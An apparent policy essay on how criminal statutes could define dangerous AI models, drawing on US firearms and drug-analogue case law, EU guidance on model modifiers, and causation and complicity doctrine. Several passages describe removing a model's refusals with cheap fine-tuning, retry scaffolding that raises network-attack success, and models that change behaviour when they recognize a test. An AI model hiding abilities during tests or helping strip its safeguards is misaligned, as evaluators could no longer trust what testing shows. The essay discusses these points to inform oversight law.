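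The new policy, from the United States Government (2026), bans federal funding for research on biological agents that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, including easier transmission and resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. In criminal law terms, "seeks" is purpose, and "achieves" is a result with no mental element. "Substantial risk" resembles recklessness, except that the researcher need not be aware of the risk. Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes may still get funding after an independent body reviews it. The policy keeps the old phrase about non-trivial likelihood but now uses it to define having "the potential" for an outcome.

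The policy therefore has at least two levels of probability but sets no number for either. A 90 percent chance is a substantial risk and would rule out funding. A 20 percent chance might rule out funding or send the project to the independent reviewers, and a 2 percent chance might do either or have no effect. The policy also covers any biological agent, whereas the 2024 version relied mainly on lists.

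Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the policy's vagueness. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall sees it as an attempt to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. Scientists told Huxiu that researchers can hardly judge beforehand whether an experiment would break the rule. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for Biosafety Now, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case review of uncertain experiments because no list could cover everything biology will produce.

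Both sides have a point, but the consequences of a mistake are limited. A scientist who fails to recognize and report prohibited research can lose current funding and up to five years of future federal life sciences funding, and may face other penalties under existing law. The same uncertainty would be much harder to accept in a statute with a twenty-year sentence.

The new policy does address researchers who would rather not know whether their project is covered. Before applying for funds, the lead scientist must determine whether the project falls under the definitions and confirm the answer in writing. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and if one is deliberately false, the scientist and the institution can lose their funding. An AI law could similarly require developers to sign a forecast and require audits of a sample of the low ones. The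 auditors would need the developer's small-scale results and training plans to judge whether a forecast of 2 percent was honest.

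## Firearms and drug laws that define prohibited things by what they do

People in the United States already go to prison for possessing objects that a statute defines by what they do. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. A weapon that cannot fire now therefore still counts if its maker designed it to fire or if someone could easily convert it. The definition also includes starter guns, which fire blanks. Businesses that make or sell firearms need a license and must keep records and check buyers' backgrounds.

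The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machinegun as any weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot automatically, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". Possessing an unregistered one carries up to ten years in prison. The definition also covers parts for converting another gun into a machinegun. According to *Garland v. Cargill*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, a single part counts only if it is meant "solely and exclusively" for conversion.

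"Restored" implies that the weapon had the ability before, whereas "converted" can cover a new ability. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for hacking help but the underlying skill is still there, someone who fine-tunes the model to stop refusing has restored the ability. If the model never learned to hack, they would have to convert it. An AI statute should specify which term it means, because almost any model can be converted into a more dangerous one with enough further training.

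### A rifle with a hidden ability

Police and federal agents searched the home of a man named Staples and found an AR-15 rifle. The AR-15 is a relative of the army's M-16 that civilians can buy, and it normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. A metal stop prevents owners from using an M-16 switch to select automatic fire. Someone had filed away the stop on this rifle and installed several M-16 parts. When the agents tested it, it fired more than one shot per pull. Staples testified that it had never done that for him, and that it often failed even to load the next round by itself.

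The trial judge told the jury that Staples needed to know only that he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated, not every characteristic that brought his gun under the statute. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction by seven votes to two, holding that the prosecution had to prove he knew the rifle had the features that made it a machinegun.

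The statute did not mention knowledge, but American courts presume that Congress intends criminal laws to require it. The main exception is for items so obviously dangerous that their owners should expect strict regulation. In an earlier case about hand grenades, the Court had not required proof that the owner knew they were unregistered, since hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that having grenades is a crime. Guns were different because about half of American homes had one. Ordinary wear can also make a semiautomatic rifle fire automatically without changing how it looks. Without a knowledge requirement, someone who inherited such a rifle and left it in the attic could have faced ten years in prison, and the length of that sentence was a further reason to require knowledge.

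The same reasoning would probably protect a company that did not know its model could break into networks, if Congress banned possession of such models but did not specify a mental element. A prosecutor might reply that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is more like a grenade than a hunting rifle. Millions of people use large models, but very few possess the weights of one, and those who do know that governments are worried about them. The Court also said that Congress could explicitly remove the knowledge requirement, so *Staples* does little to restrain a legislature that wants to punish people who did not know what their models could do.

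### Bump stocks

In October 2017, a gunman fired into a crowd at a Las Vegas music festival, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. He had fitted his rifles with bump stocks, which let a rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil so that the trigger repeatedly hits the shooter's finger. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had decided more than ten times that bump stocks did not turn rifles into machineguns. In 2018 it reversed itself and gave owners 90 days to destroy the devices or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two and sued to challenge the decision.

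In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled for Cargill by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an AR-15's trigger has to reset after every shot, with or without a bump stock, so each shot needs its own "function of the trigger". He added that the rifle did not fire automatically either, because the shooter had to keep pushing it forward with the other hand.

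Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that "function of the trigger" means the shooter's act that starts the gun firing, and that a single pull was enough to start continuous fire. She put the firing rate of an AR-15 at about 60 rounds a minute for an ordinary person, up to 180 for a professional, and 400 to 800 with a bump stock, compared with 700 to 950 for an M-16. Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority, but he thought the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock. He said Congress could amend the law.

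The definition of a machinegun is therefore less functional than it looks, because the statute describes one mechanism for producing rapid fire rather than the rapid fire that people fear. An AI law that used a phrase like "without human help" could have the same flaw. Suppose a developer sells a model that can run a 20-step network attack but pauses after each step until the user presses a key. The user needs no skill, but the developer could argue that the attack requires human help, much as the bump stock required a push. ControlAI's British draft avoids this problem because its test is whether the system could do the work independently.

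Thomas pointed out that Congress could have defined machineguns by their rate of fire. That definition would cover bump stocks, but whether a rifle met it would depend on who was shooting. Some people can fire an ordinary AR-15 very rapidly by hooking their trigger finger through a belt loop and pushing the rifle forward. If the law banned any rifle that "can" fire 400 rounds a minute, the few people with this skill might make millions of ordinary rifles illegal. A ban on AI models that "can" break into networks has the same problem, because what a model can do also depends on who is using it.

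### Unfinished guns

Some companies sell kits of gun parts for people to assemble at home. Many sellers said the kits were not firearms, so they sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule treating a kit as a firearm if its buyer could readily complete it. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the Gun Control Act did not cover any kit, however complete.

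In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which contained every part of a semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

Gorsuch first had to decide whether the kit was a "weapon". He reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured object for an unfinished one if its purpose is clear. For example, someone may say he bought a table at IKEA before he has assembled it. The statute likewise counts starter guns as weapons, although they cannot yet fire bullets.

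The Court also used starter guns to gauge how much work "readily" allows. Someone with no special knowledge can convert a starter gun in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware store. Since the statute covers starter guns, that much work must count as ready conversion, and the kit required no more. Gorsuch acknowledged that other kits might be too incomplete to qualify and left those cases for later.

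The definition of a firearm depends on what an object is made for as well as what it can do. The Court noted that some industrial tools use an explosive to fire a projectile but are not firearms, because they are not made for combat. A general AI model is more like one of those tools than like a pistol kit. If a developer is building an office assistant, it is hard to call the half-trained model an unfinished weapon, even if it will eventually be good at hacking. An offense defined by capability, with no test of purpose, would therefore be broader than gun law, because it would cover models that were not made as weapons.

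### Lists of features

From 1994 to 2004, a federal ban on "assault weapons" relied mainly on names and visible features. It named certain guns, including Colt's AR-15, and banned copies of them. It also covered any semiautomatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of these features:

- a folding or telescoping stock;
- a pistol grip that stuck out below the action;
- a bayonet mount;
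- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel made to take one;
- a grenade launcher.

A manufacturer could check a rifle against this list in a few minutes, so the law gave about as much notice as a criminal law can. A manufacturer could also remove features until the rifle was legal. Colt and others sold versions of the AR-15 under new names, without the bayonet mount or flash suppressor but with the pistol grip, since the law allowed one feature. These rifles fired the same ammunition as quickly as the old ones. The law's ten-round limit on new magazines was more directly related to the danger, because it affected how long someone could shoot before reloading.

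Developers could get around an AI law that banned named models or particular network designs in the same way, by renaming a model or changing its design slightly while keeping its abilities. A list of permitted designs is harder to get around, because anything new stays illegal until someone approves it. The MIRI draft treaty takes this approach to large training runs, where inspectors may approve only listed methods. This approach also delays the use of harmless new methods.

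Despite *Cargill*, functional definitions are better than lists at covering devices that legislators would not have thought of. In her dissent in that case, Sotomayor described a 2003 case in which a man had put a motorized fishing reel inside his rifle's trigger guard. When he pressed a switch, the reel turned and worked the trigger repeatedly. A federal appeals court held that the rifle was a machinegun.

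### Drugs that resemble banned drugs

Drug makers can also alter a banned drug slightly and sell the new version until the government adds it to a schedule. Congress tried to stop this with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The law treats a substance sold for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Most courts also require either that its effects on the nervous system are substantially similar or stronger, or that the seller claimed or intended such effects.

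The Act does not define how to measure similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET because the Act was too vague as applied to it. Government chemists had disagreed about whether AET's structure was similar enough to a banned drug's. Other courts have generally upheld the Act and left juries to choose between rival experts. As a result, a chemist can know a new drug's exact structure and still not know whether selling it is a crime.

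In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court settled what prosecutors must prove a seller knew. Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. The Court held that prosecutors can show that the seller knew the substance was illegal under federal drug law, even if he did not know what it was. Alternatively, they can show that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The jury instructions at McFadden's trial had not required either, so the Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the error mattered.

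Under a similar rule, a company that sold a model knowing it could complete 58 percent of the network attacks would be guilty even if it had never read the statute. But the rule would not work well for training, because a developer with a 31 percent forecast cannot know the features of a model that does not exist yet.

Under *McFadden*, a seller who knows a drug's structure and effects also takes the risk that a jury will later find them similar enough to those of a banned drug. I would not copy this rule into a ban on AI models "substantially similar" to a prohibited one. Chemists can at least compare the structures of two drugs, but two models with the same design can have very different abilities if their developers trained them on different data. A court would have to judge similarity by the models' effects alone, with no standard for how similar they must be.

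### How far the comparison with guns holds

These firearms cases depend on three facts about guns. A gun's design determines what it does, firing it shows what it does, and it works the same way for everyone. These facts have some exceptions even for guns, and all three are much less true of AI models.

An engineer could have drawn the diagrams in *Cargill* before anyone built the rifle, but a developer cannot tell in the same way from a training plan whether the finished model will be able to break into a network. Nor can anyone yet open the finished model and reliably find the part responsible, as an agent can open a rifle and find M-16 parts. The closest equivalent among guns is a rifle that has become automatic through wear. Guns are a better comparison if the developer trained the model specifically on network attacks, because the training files are then the same kind of evidence as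 the filed-down metal stop.

In *Staples*, the Supreme Court did not expect prosecutors to have much trouble proving knowledge, partly because anyone who fires an automatic weapon finds out immediately what it is. A company could use a model every day for a year without learning that it can design a pathogen, if nobody there has a reason to ask it to. A test that fails to find this ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Staples claimed that his rifle jammed when he used it and fired for a federal agent, but a rifle cannot change its behavior because it recognizes a test, as some models do.

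The legal definition of a machinegun depends on the number of shots per trigger pull, which stays the same whoever is shooting. An AR-15 fires once per pull for a beginner or a champion, although the champion pulls faster. An equivalent for AI is hard to think of because a model's success depends so much on how its user elicits its capabilities. A legislature could come close by defining the crime by a model's score under fixed test conditions. That score would not depend on the user, although someone might still get more out of the model outside the test.

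Models are easier to classify than guns in one respect, because every copy of a model's weights is identical, while two AR-15s from the same factory can wear differently. A successful test on one copy of a model therefore proves what all the others can do under the same conditions.

The comparison to firearms works best when a developer has suppressed a dangerous ability and other people know how to restore it. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, which is quite close to filing the metal stop off an AR-15. The developer can try the known methods before sharing the weights, so it has little excuse for not knowing whether they work.

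### When a model is easy to modify

Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill would have banned systems that someone could easily modify to become superintelligent. The ATF's definition of "readily" offers a way to give "easily" some content. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the process must be "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest available. The ATF considers eight factors, all of which have a counterpart for AI:

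| Factor | Question about an unfinished gun | Question about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does finishing it take? | How long does the further training take? |
| Ease | How difficult is the work? | Does the method usually work on the first try? |
| Expertise | What skill does the person need? | Could an ordinary programmer do it? |
| Equipment | What tools does it take? | How many chips does it take? |
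| Parts | Can the person get what is missing? | Can they get the weights and training examples? |
| Expense | What does it cost? | What do the chips, data and staff cost? |
| Scope | How much of the gun has to change? | How much does the model have to learn? |
| Feasibility | Would the work damage the gun? | Would the training ruin the model's other abilities? |

Suppose there are three versions of the planned model, with its 400 billion active parameters, and none of them will carry out a network attack. The first has the skill but refuses to use it, and fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of published examples would stop the refusals. The second knows programming but little about attacks, and would need 20 billion tokens of specialized material. The third is poor at programming too and would need 2 trillion tokens. Someone with the weights rents 128 of the chips used in earlier examples, at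 the same prices:

| Version | Further training compute | Time on 128 chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to attack | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 8 minutes | $17 |
| Knows little about attacks | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | 11 days | $34,000 |
| Poor at programming too | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 years | $3.4 million |

The first version is like the 21-minute pistol kit, even allowing a few hours to set up the software, and the third is like the pile of logs. The second is hard to classify, because 11 days and $34,000 would be easy for a criminal gang but difficult for a teenager. The cost of the chips also leaves out what may be the hardest part, finding 20 billion tokens of good material and someone who knows how to use it, so a developer could not be sure how a jury would decide.

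Congress could reduce the doubt by including an example in the statute, as it did with starter guns. It could provide that a modification is easy if a competent programmer with no background in the dangerous field could complete it within a week, for less than $10,000, using publicly available materials. These numbers are only illustrative. The first version would then be illegal and the other two legal, at least until someone published a cheaper method.

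New methods can make an unchanged model easier to modify. Few people could make a gun at home in 1968 because the equipment cost too much, but 3D printing and better plastics have changed that. AI can change much faster. If a student published a technique that let anyone add the missing skill to the second version in an afternoon, every company holding that version would have an easily modified system. The statute should therefore count only methods that were public or known to the developer when it finished or supplied the model, and a separate duty to act should cover later discoveries.

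How easily a model can be modified also depends on who has access to its weights. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, outsiders cannot fine-tune the model unless the developer sells that service. The same model could be easy for them to modify once the weights are published. A statute that punishes training would therefore have to specify who might modify the model, because when training ends, usually only the developer's own staff can, and they can do it easily.

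Gun makers can ask the ATF to classify a product before they sell it. They must submit any tools, templates, instructions and marketing materials they supply with it, which the agency may consider. An AI agency could likewise require a developer that published a fine-tuning guide with its model to submit both. But a favorable answer may not last. The ATF's 2022 rule canceled its earlier decisions that certain unfinished parts were not firearms, and companies relying on those decisions had to ask again.

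## Who is responsible when capabilities are added after training

An AI model can gain an ability after its training ends through the work of several unconnected people. Its developer may fine-tune it, someone else may fine-tune a published copy, a customer may write software around it, and a user may pay for more computing time per answer. A statute against producing a dangerous model has to specify which of them counts as its producer.

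### How a finished model improves

Fine-tuning usually needs far less data than pretraining because the pretrained model already has most of the skills a new task requires, such as language and programming, and only needs training to apply them.

Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory or a way to run many steps. It does not change the model's parameters. A language model by itself only writes text. Scaffolding can run the code the model writes, return the result and prompt it for the next step, so a model that could otherwise only describe a network attack can carry one out.

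Inference-time compute is the computation done when someone uses the model. A user can have the model reason at length before answering, or have it try a problem 100 times and keep the best attempt.

To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed them as extra training compute. If an improved model trained with C operations does as well on a test as an unimproved one trained with C′, then

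compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

They calculated the gains from other researchers' published results. Most techniques had a gain above 5 and some had one above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Four examples show how differently the costs can fall:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 (facts, math, dates) | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
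| Telling the model to reason step by step | Over 9 (many tests) | None | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent with memory and subtasks | Over 10 (programming) | None | About 80 times |
| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 (math) | About 0.05% | 200 times |

With a gain of 5 on a test, the planned model would do as well on it as a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although its own total would still be about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a gain on one test may not carry over to others. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 at that task but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and did not know how the gains would change as models grew.

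Gains from different people's work can also combine. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of more than 67 on math tests. When researchers also had the model answer many times and took the most common answer, the gain on two math tests exceeded 2,000. A company could fine-tune the model and its customer could add the repeated answering, so neither would have produced the whole improvement.

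The best recent measurement of scaffolding's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model under two harnesses, or scaffolds. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored at most 62.7 percent. The other harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compressed long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored as high as 99.9 percent.

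ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks. With the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum, although turning reasoning off gave 35.2 percent. With the other harness, every setting scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. The effect of the user's choice of setting therefore depended almost entirely on software someone else had written. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so a cap on spending would not have prevented the better result.

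These are harmless games with fixed rules, so a 37-point gap here does not mean a similar gap in hacking. But other models have shown similar jumps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model using the official harness had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress its conversations.

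Reinforcement learning after pretraining has also become a larger part of development. For R1, DeepSeek used roughly 20 percent of compute after pretraining. Erben and colleagues list reinforcement learning, inference-time reasoning and AI-written training data among the changes that have weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability. They add that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

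### What this does to each definition

If the compute limit is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a model planned to use 4.8 × 10²⁵ is legal. Its developer can then fine-tune it on another 830 billion tokens before reaching the limit, which is more than enough to add a dangerous skill. Scaffolding adds no training compute.

Counting inference-time compute toward the limit would not help, because chatbots that help with homework would exceed the limit long before an attacker did. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an attack that used a million tokens would need 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one sixty-millionth of the compute used in training. A popular chatbot can use far more compute answering its users than its developer used to train it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

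A capability-defined offense would cover the new ability, but the ability may belong to no single thing that a person made. Take the statute that forbids a model able to complete half of a set of 20-step network attacks. Suppose the planned model completes 20 percent of them under the statutory test. If the steps are equally hard, it succeeds at each one 92.3 percent of the time. A customer then writes a short program that checks each step and, if it failed, has the model try once more. The chance of getting past a step becomes

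1 − (1 − 0.923)² = 99.4%

and the chance of completing the whole attack rises to 89 percent. This assumes that the program can recognize a failure, that the second try is independent of the first, and that the failed step did not alert anyone. A real target might lock the intruder out. Still, a page of code could take an unchanged model from well below the legal line to well above it.

If the statute forbids a *model* with the ability and fixes the tools used in the test, the planned model stays legal and the customer has not produced a model at all. If it forbids a *system*, the customer has built an illegal system from two legal parts. Clause 2 of ControlAI's UK draft covers any system that can adapt its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify, which seems broad enough to include a model and the software around it. Forbidding systems covers more of the danger, but it also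 lets a person commit the crime without training anything.

### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the "provider" of the modified model, and takes over its developer's duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their practical indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

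For the planned model, the line is

(4.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The number of parameters stays the same, so this amounts to a third of the original tokens, or about 6.7 trillion. The work would take 23 days on the 20,000 chips from earlier examples and cost about $11 million at 2024 rental prices. The changes discussed so far are much smaller:

| Change to the planned model | Training compute | Share of the one-third line |
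|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals (10 million tokens) | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.00015% |
| Adding skill at network attacks (20 billion tokens) | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of written examples | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on a trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 20% |
| Teaching programming and network attacks (2 trillion tokens) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% |

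Even an outsider who copied DeepSeek's proportions would use only a quarter of the pretraining compute, and so would not become a provider. The European Commission accepts that few modifications qualify today and expects the number to grow. The rule also applies to each modifier separately. If five companies fine-tuned a model one after another, each building on the previous version and using a quarter of the original compute, the total compute would more than double, but none of them would become a provider.

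A lower threshold applies to modifiers who cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. For models in the systemic-risk class, which would include the planned model, it is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under that threshold, whoever made the last change in the table would become a provider. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the original compute total.

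Anyone who modifies a model enough to become its new provider faces fairly mild consequences. The new provider has to document only its own changes. For a systemic-risk model, it must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The guidelines expressly do not apply to liability under other EU laws.

As a test for criminal responsibility, the rule would exempt nearly everyone. Someone could remove the planned model's refusals for $17 in chip time and still count as an ordinary user. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar gap. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the bill would have treated a fine-tuned model as a separate model only above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the European threshold for the planned model.

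The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. Foreseeability is a sensible basis for dividing responsibility, but the amount of compute is a poor guide to what a provider can foresee. Every developer can foresee that people will try to remove a model's refusals, but hardly any could foresee that someone would fine-tune it on 20 billion tokens of stolen network records. Removing refusals takes almost no compute, and the fine-tuning takes little more. A companion to the study by Erben and colleagues proposes classifying modified models by how their behavior changes, which would come closer to what a criminal court needs to know.

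### Causing a crime and helping with one

To prove that someone caused a dangerous model to exist, prosecutors must show that the model would not have existed without that person's act and that the connection is close enough to justify blame. The original developer always meets the first condition, because the later capabilities were added to the model it built.

The second condition often fails if another person freely chose to bring about the result. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man had freely and knowingly chosen to inject himself. The *Model Penal Code* has no fixed rule about intervening people. Its test is generally whether the result was too remote or accidental to count against the accused, which gives an American jury more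 room to hold the person who acted first responsible.

Someone who did not cause a crime can still be guilty of helping with it. English law requires an intention to assist. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that foreseeing another person's crime is evidence of that intention but cannot replace it. The Model Penal Code normally requires the helper to act with the purpose of promoting the crime. For crimes defined by a result, however, a helper can be guilty if they deliberately helped with the conduct and had the state of mind the crime requires about the result. If the offense requires recklessness, someone could therefore be convicted for deliberately helping with the training while being reckless about what it would produce.

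ControlAI's draft avoids most of these questions by making facilitation a separate offense. Under clause 7, the prosecution only has to show that the accused recklessly facilitated the development of a superintelligence, not that anyone else committed a crime or that the accused wanted them to.

### A developer that fine-tunes its own model

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the planned model on 100 billion tokens of programming examples, and its success rate at the network attacks rises from 20 to 55 percent. No outsider intervened, so the developer caused the result. Total compute is now 4.82 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the limit.

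The developer also had better information than it did before pretraining, because it could test the finished model, fine-tune a copy on a tenth of the data, and measure how much the success rate changed. If that trial showed a steep rise, an executive who then approved the full run would have trouble denying recklessness. A developer that skipped the trial would have less protection under the UK draft than under the ordinary meaning of recklessness.

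Dividing the work among teams should not reduce the company's responsibility. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so renaming the model does not make it a new one. Responsibility is harder to assign to individual employees. An engineer who worked on pretraining but left before anyone planned the fine-tuning still contributed to the result, so Clause 22 of the UK draft could apply, and the engineer might need its narrow defense. The court must consider each person's role and control when sentencing them, but this happens only after conviction.

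The developer may also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads the examples, and the developer trains the model on its own computers and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who modified the model. It suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. For a crime, it would make more sense to ask who knew what the examples were for. A customer who disguised attack material as programming exercises is the main offender, but a developer that never screens uploads is also taking a risk.

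### A stranger who fine-tunes published weights

If the developer publishes the planned model and a stranger fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of attack material, the stranger is the producer. In an English court, the stranger's deliberate choice would probably break the chain of causation, as in *Kennedy*. The developer would be an accomplice only if it intended to help with the crime. Publishing a model for general use does not show that intent, even if the developer knew some people would misuse it.

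An American prosecutor using the Model Penal Code's rule could argue that the developer deliberately helped people fine-tune the model and was reckless about what they would make. The developer would answer that it meant to help with fine-tuning in general, not with any particular stranger's project. That answer would be weaker if the developer had also published a guide to training the model on network attacks.

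The developer's legal position is worse if the model already had the capability but refused to use it. If the statutory test allows testers to remove refusals with public methods, the model had the prohibited capability when training ended. The developer then produced that capability, and the person who later removed the refusals only exposed it. The legislature has to settle in the test whether a capability counts as new, because the law of complicity was never meant to decide that.

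Under clause 7, the developer could be guilty of recklessly facilitating superintelligence even if nobody else downloaded the weights. Publishing any strong model facilitates further development in the ordinary sense, so guilt would depend almost entirely on whether the risk was substantial and whether a reasonable developer would have published the model. The drafters could narrow the clause by requiring that the release add something people could not already get, since another model of the same quality as those already available would help almost no one.

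The stranger's location also matters, because under clause 38 a person commits no offense solely through activities carried out wholly outside Britain. If the stranger works in another country, there may be no offense for a British employee to have contributed to under clause 22. Clause 7 still applies to the developer's own release from London. A foreign developer is treated as acting in Britain if it "causes" the activities to take place there, which again raises the question from *Kennedy* of whether a developer causes what the person who downloaded the model freely chose to do.

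### A customer who builds scaffolding

The customer who wrote the retry program did not change the model's weights. Under a statute that covers systems, that customer still produced the prohibited capability by combining the program with the model, and is guilty if they had the required state of mind. Someone who wrote the program to break into other people's networks plainly had that state of mind.

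In practice, the customer may have written very little of the scaffolding. *PRO-LONG* (2026) introduced a method that logs everything an agent sees and does, and the agent searches the log by writing code. The developers of an agent-building toolkit added this method to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the model's score rose from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. That is the developers' own figure, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. They published their code, so anyone can now use the combination, which is the work of three separate groups. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG and described the result as "the combined performance of the model and its tools".

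If a customer used this combination for hacking, the researchers would not be accomplices, because they intended to help agents remember things. The UK draft is stricter, because its presumption of a substantial risk extends to activities "materially connected with" an improvement in a precursor skill. A memory method that helps a model play games may also help it hack, so a stranger's later use could expose its inventors to the presumption. They would still be innocent if they had considered the risk reasonably. Even so, the drafters should limit the presumption to people who designed the tool for a precursor skill or knew of that use.

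How much the original developer foresaw depends on who built the scaffolding. OpenAI designed the features that took Astra to 99.9 percent, so it could hardly claim surprise if similar features made a model better at attacking networks. A developer is less likely to have foreseen something an outsider invents two years after release. Someone can also turn a harmless tool to a dangerous goal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design program that normally looked for the least toxic molecules. When it was set to find the most toxic ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Its makers could have foreseen that reversal without forecasting future technology.

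Unlike a developer that has published its model's weights, one that sells access can see how customers use the model and cut them off. It is therefore fairer to expect the developer selling access to respond to new scaffolding than to have predicted it.

### A user who only spends more compute

Suppose a user lets the unchanged planned model attempt an attack ten times. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 89 percent. At a million tokens each, the ten attempts take 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a third of what it took to remove the refusals. The user has not changed the model, so it would be odd to say that they produced a new ability. If they break into someone's network, ordinary computer crime law already covers it.

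The statute should hold the developer responsible for what the model can do at the highest reasoning setting it sells, because the developer chose that setting and can test the model at it. Otherwise, a developer could pass the test at low effort and then sell maximum effort. Responsibility for what a model achieves through repeated attempts is harder to assign because some user can always pay for more attempts. The developer should answer for abilities that appear within the test's computing budget, but not for what someone achieves with a thousand times as much computing.

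Read literally, clause 7 could apply to the user, since turning up the reasoning effort to make the system better at hacking is an activity designed to improve a precursor skill. The user's best defense is that the draft defines a material improvement as an increase in the system's "capacity", and a higher setting uses capacity the system already had. The drafters would need to extend that definition to clause 7 to make this defense secure. Clause 9, on intentionally operating a superintelligence, is the more natural charge if the system is one. But a court would probably require proof that the user knew the system was a superintelligence, and an ordinary customer who raised the setting would have no reason to suspect it.

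## Crimes of continuing after a dangerous capability is found

A legislature can avoid much of the argument over who produced a dangerous capability by criminalizing only what a developer does after discovering it. A developer could lawfully build a model that turns out to be good at attacking networks, and would commit a crime only if it trained, ran or released the model after learning what it could do.

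English law can already punish someone for failing to act on a danger they created by accident. In *R v Miller* (1983), James Miller, a squatter, fell asleep holding a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smoldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he knew he had started a fire and did nothing about it, when he could at least have called the fire brigade.

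### The elements

For an AI model, the prosecution would have to prove four things:

1. A finding: a test prescribed by the statute showed that the model has a listed capability, or an agency told the developer so in writing.
2. Knowledge: the accused knew of the finding.
3. A duty: the statute required the accused to report the finding and stop work on the model within a stated time.
4. Continuation: after that time, the accused deliberately trained, ran or released the model without permission.

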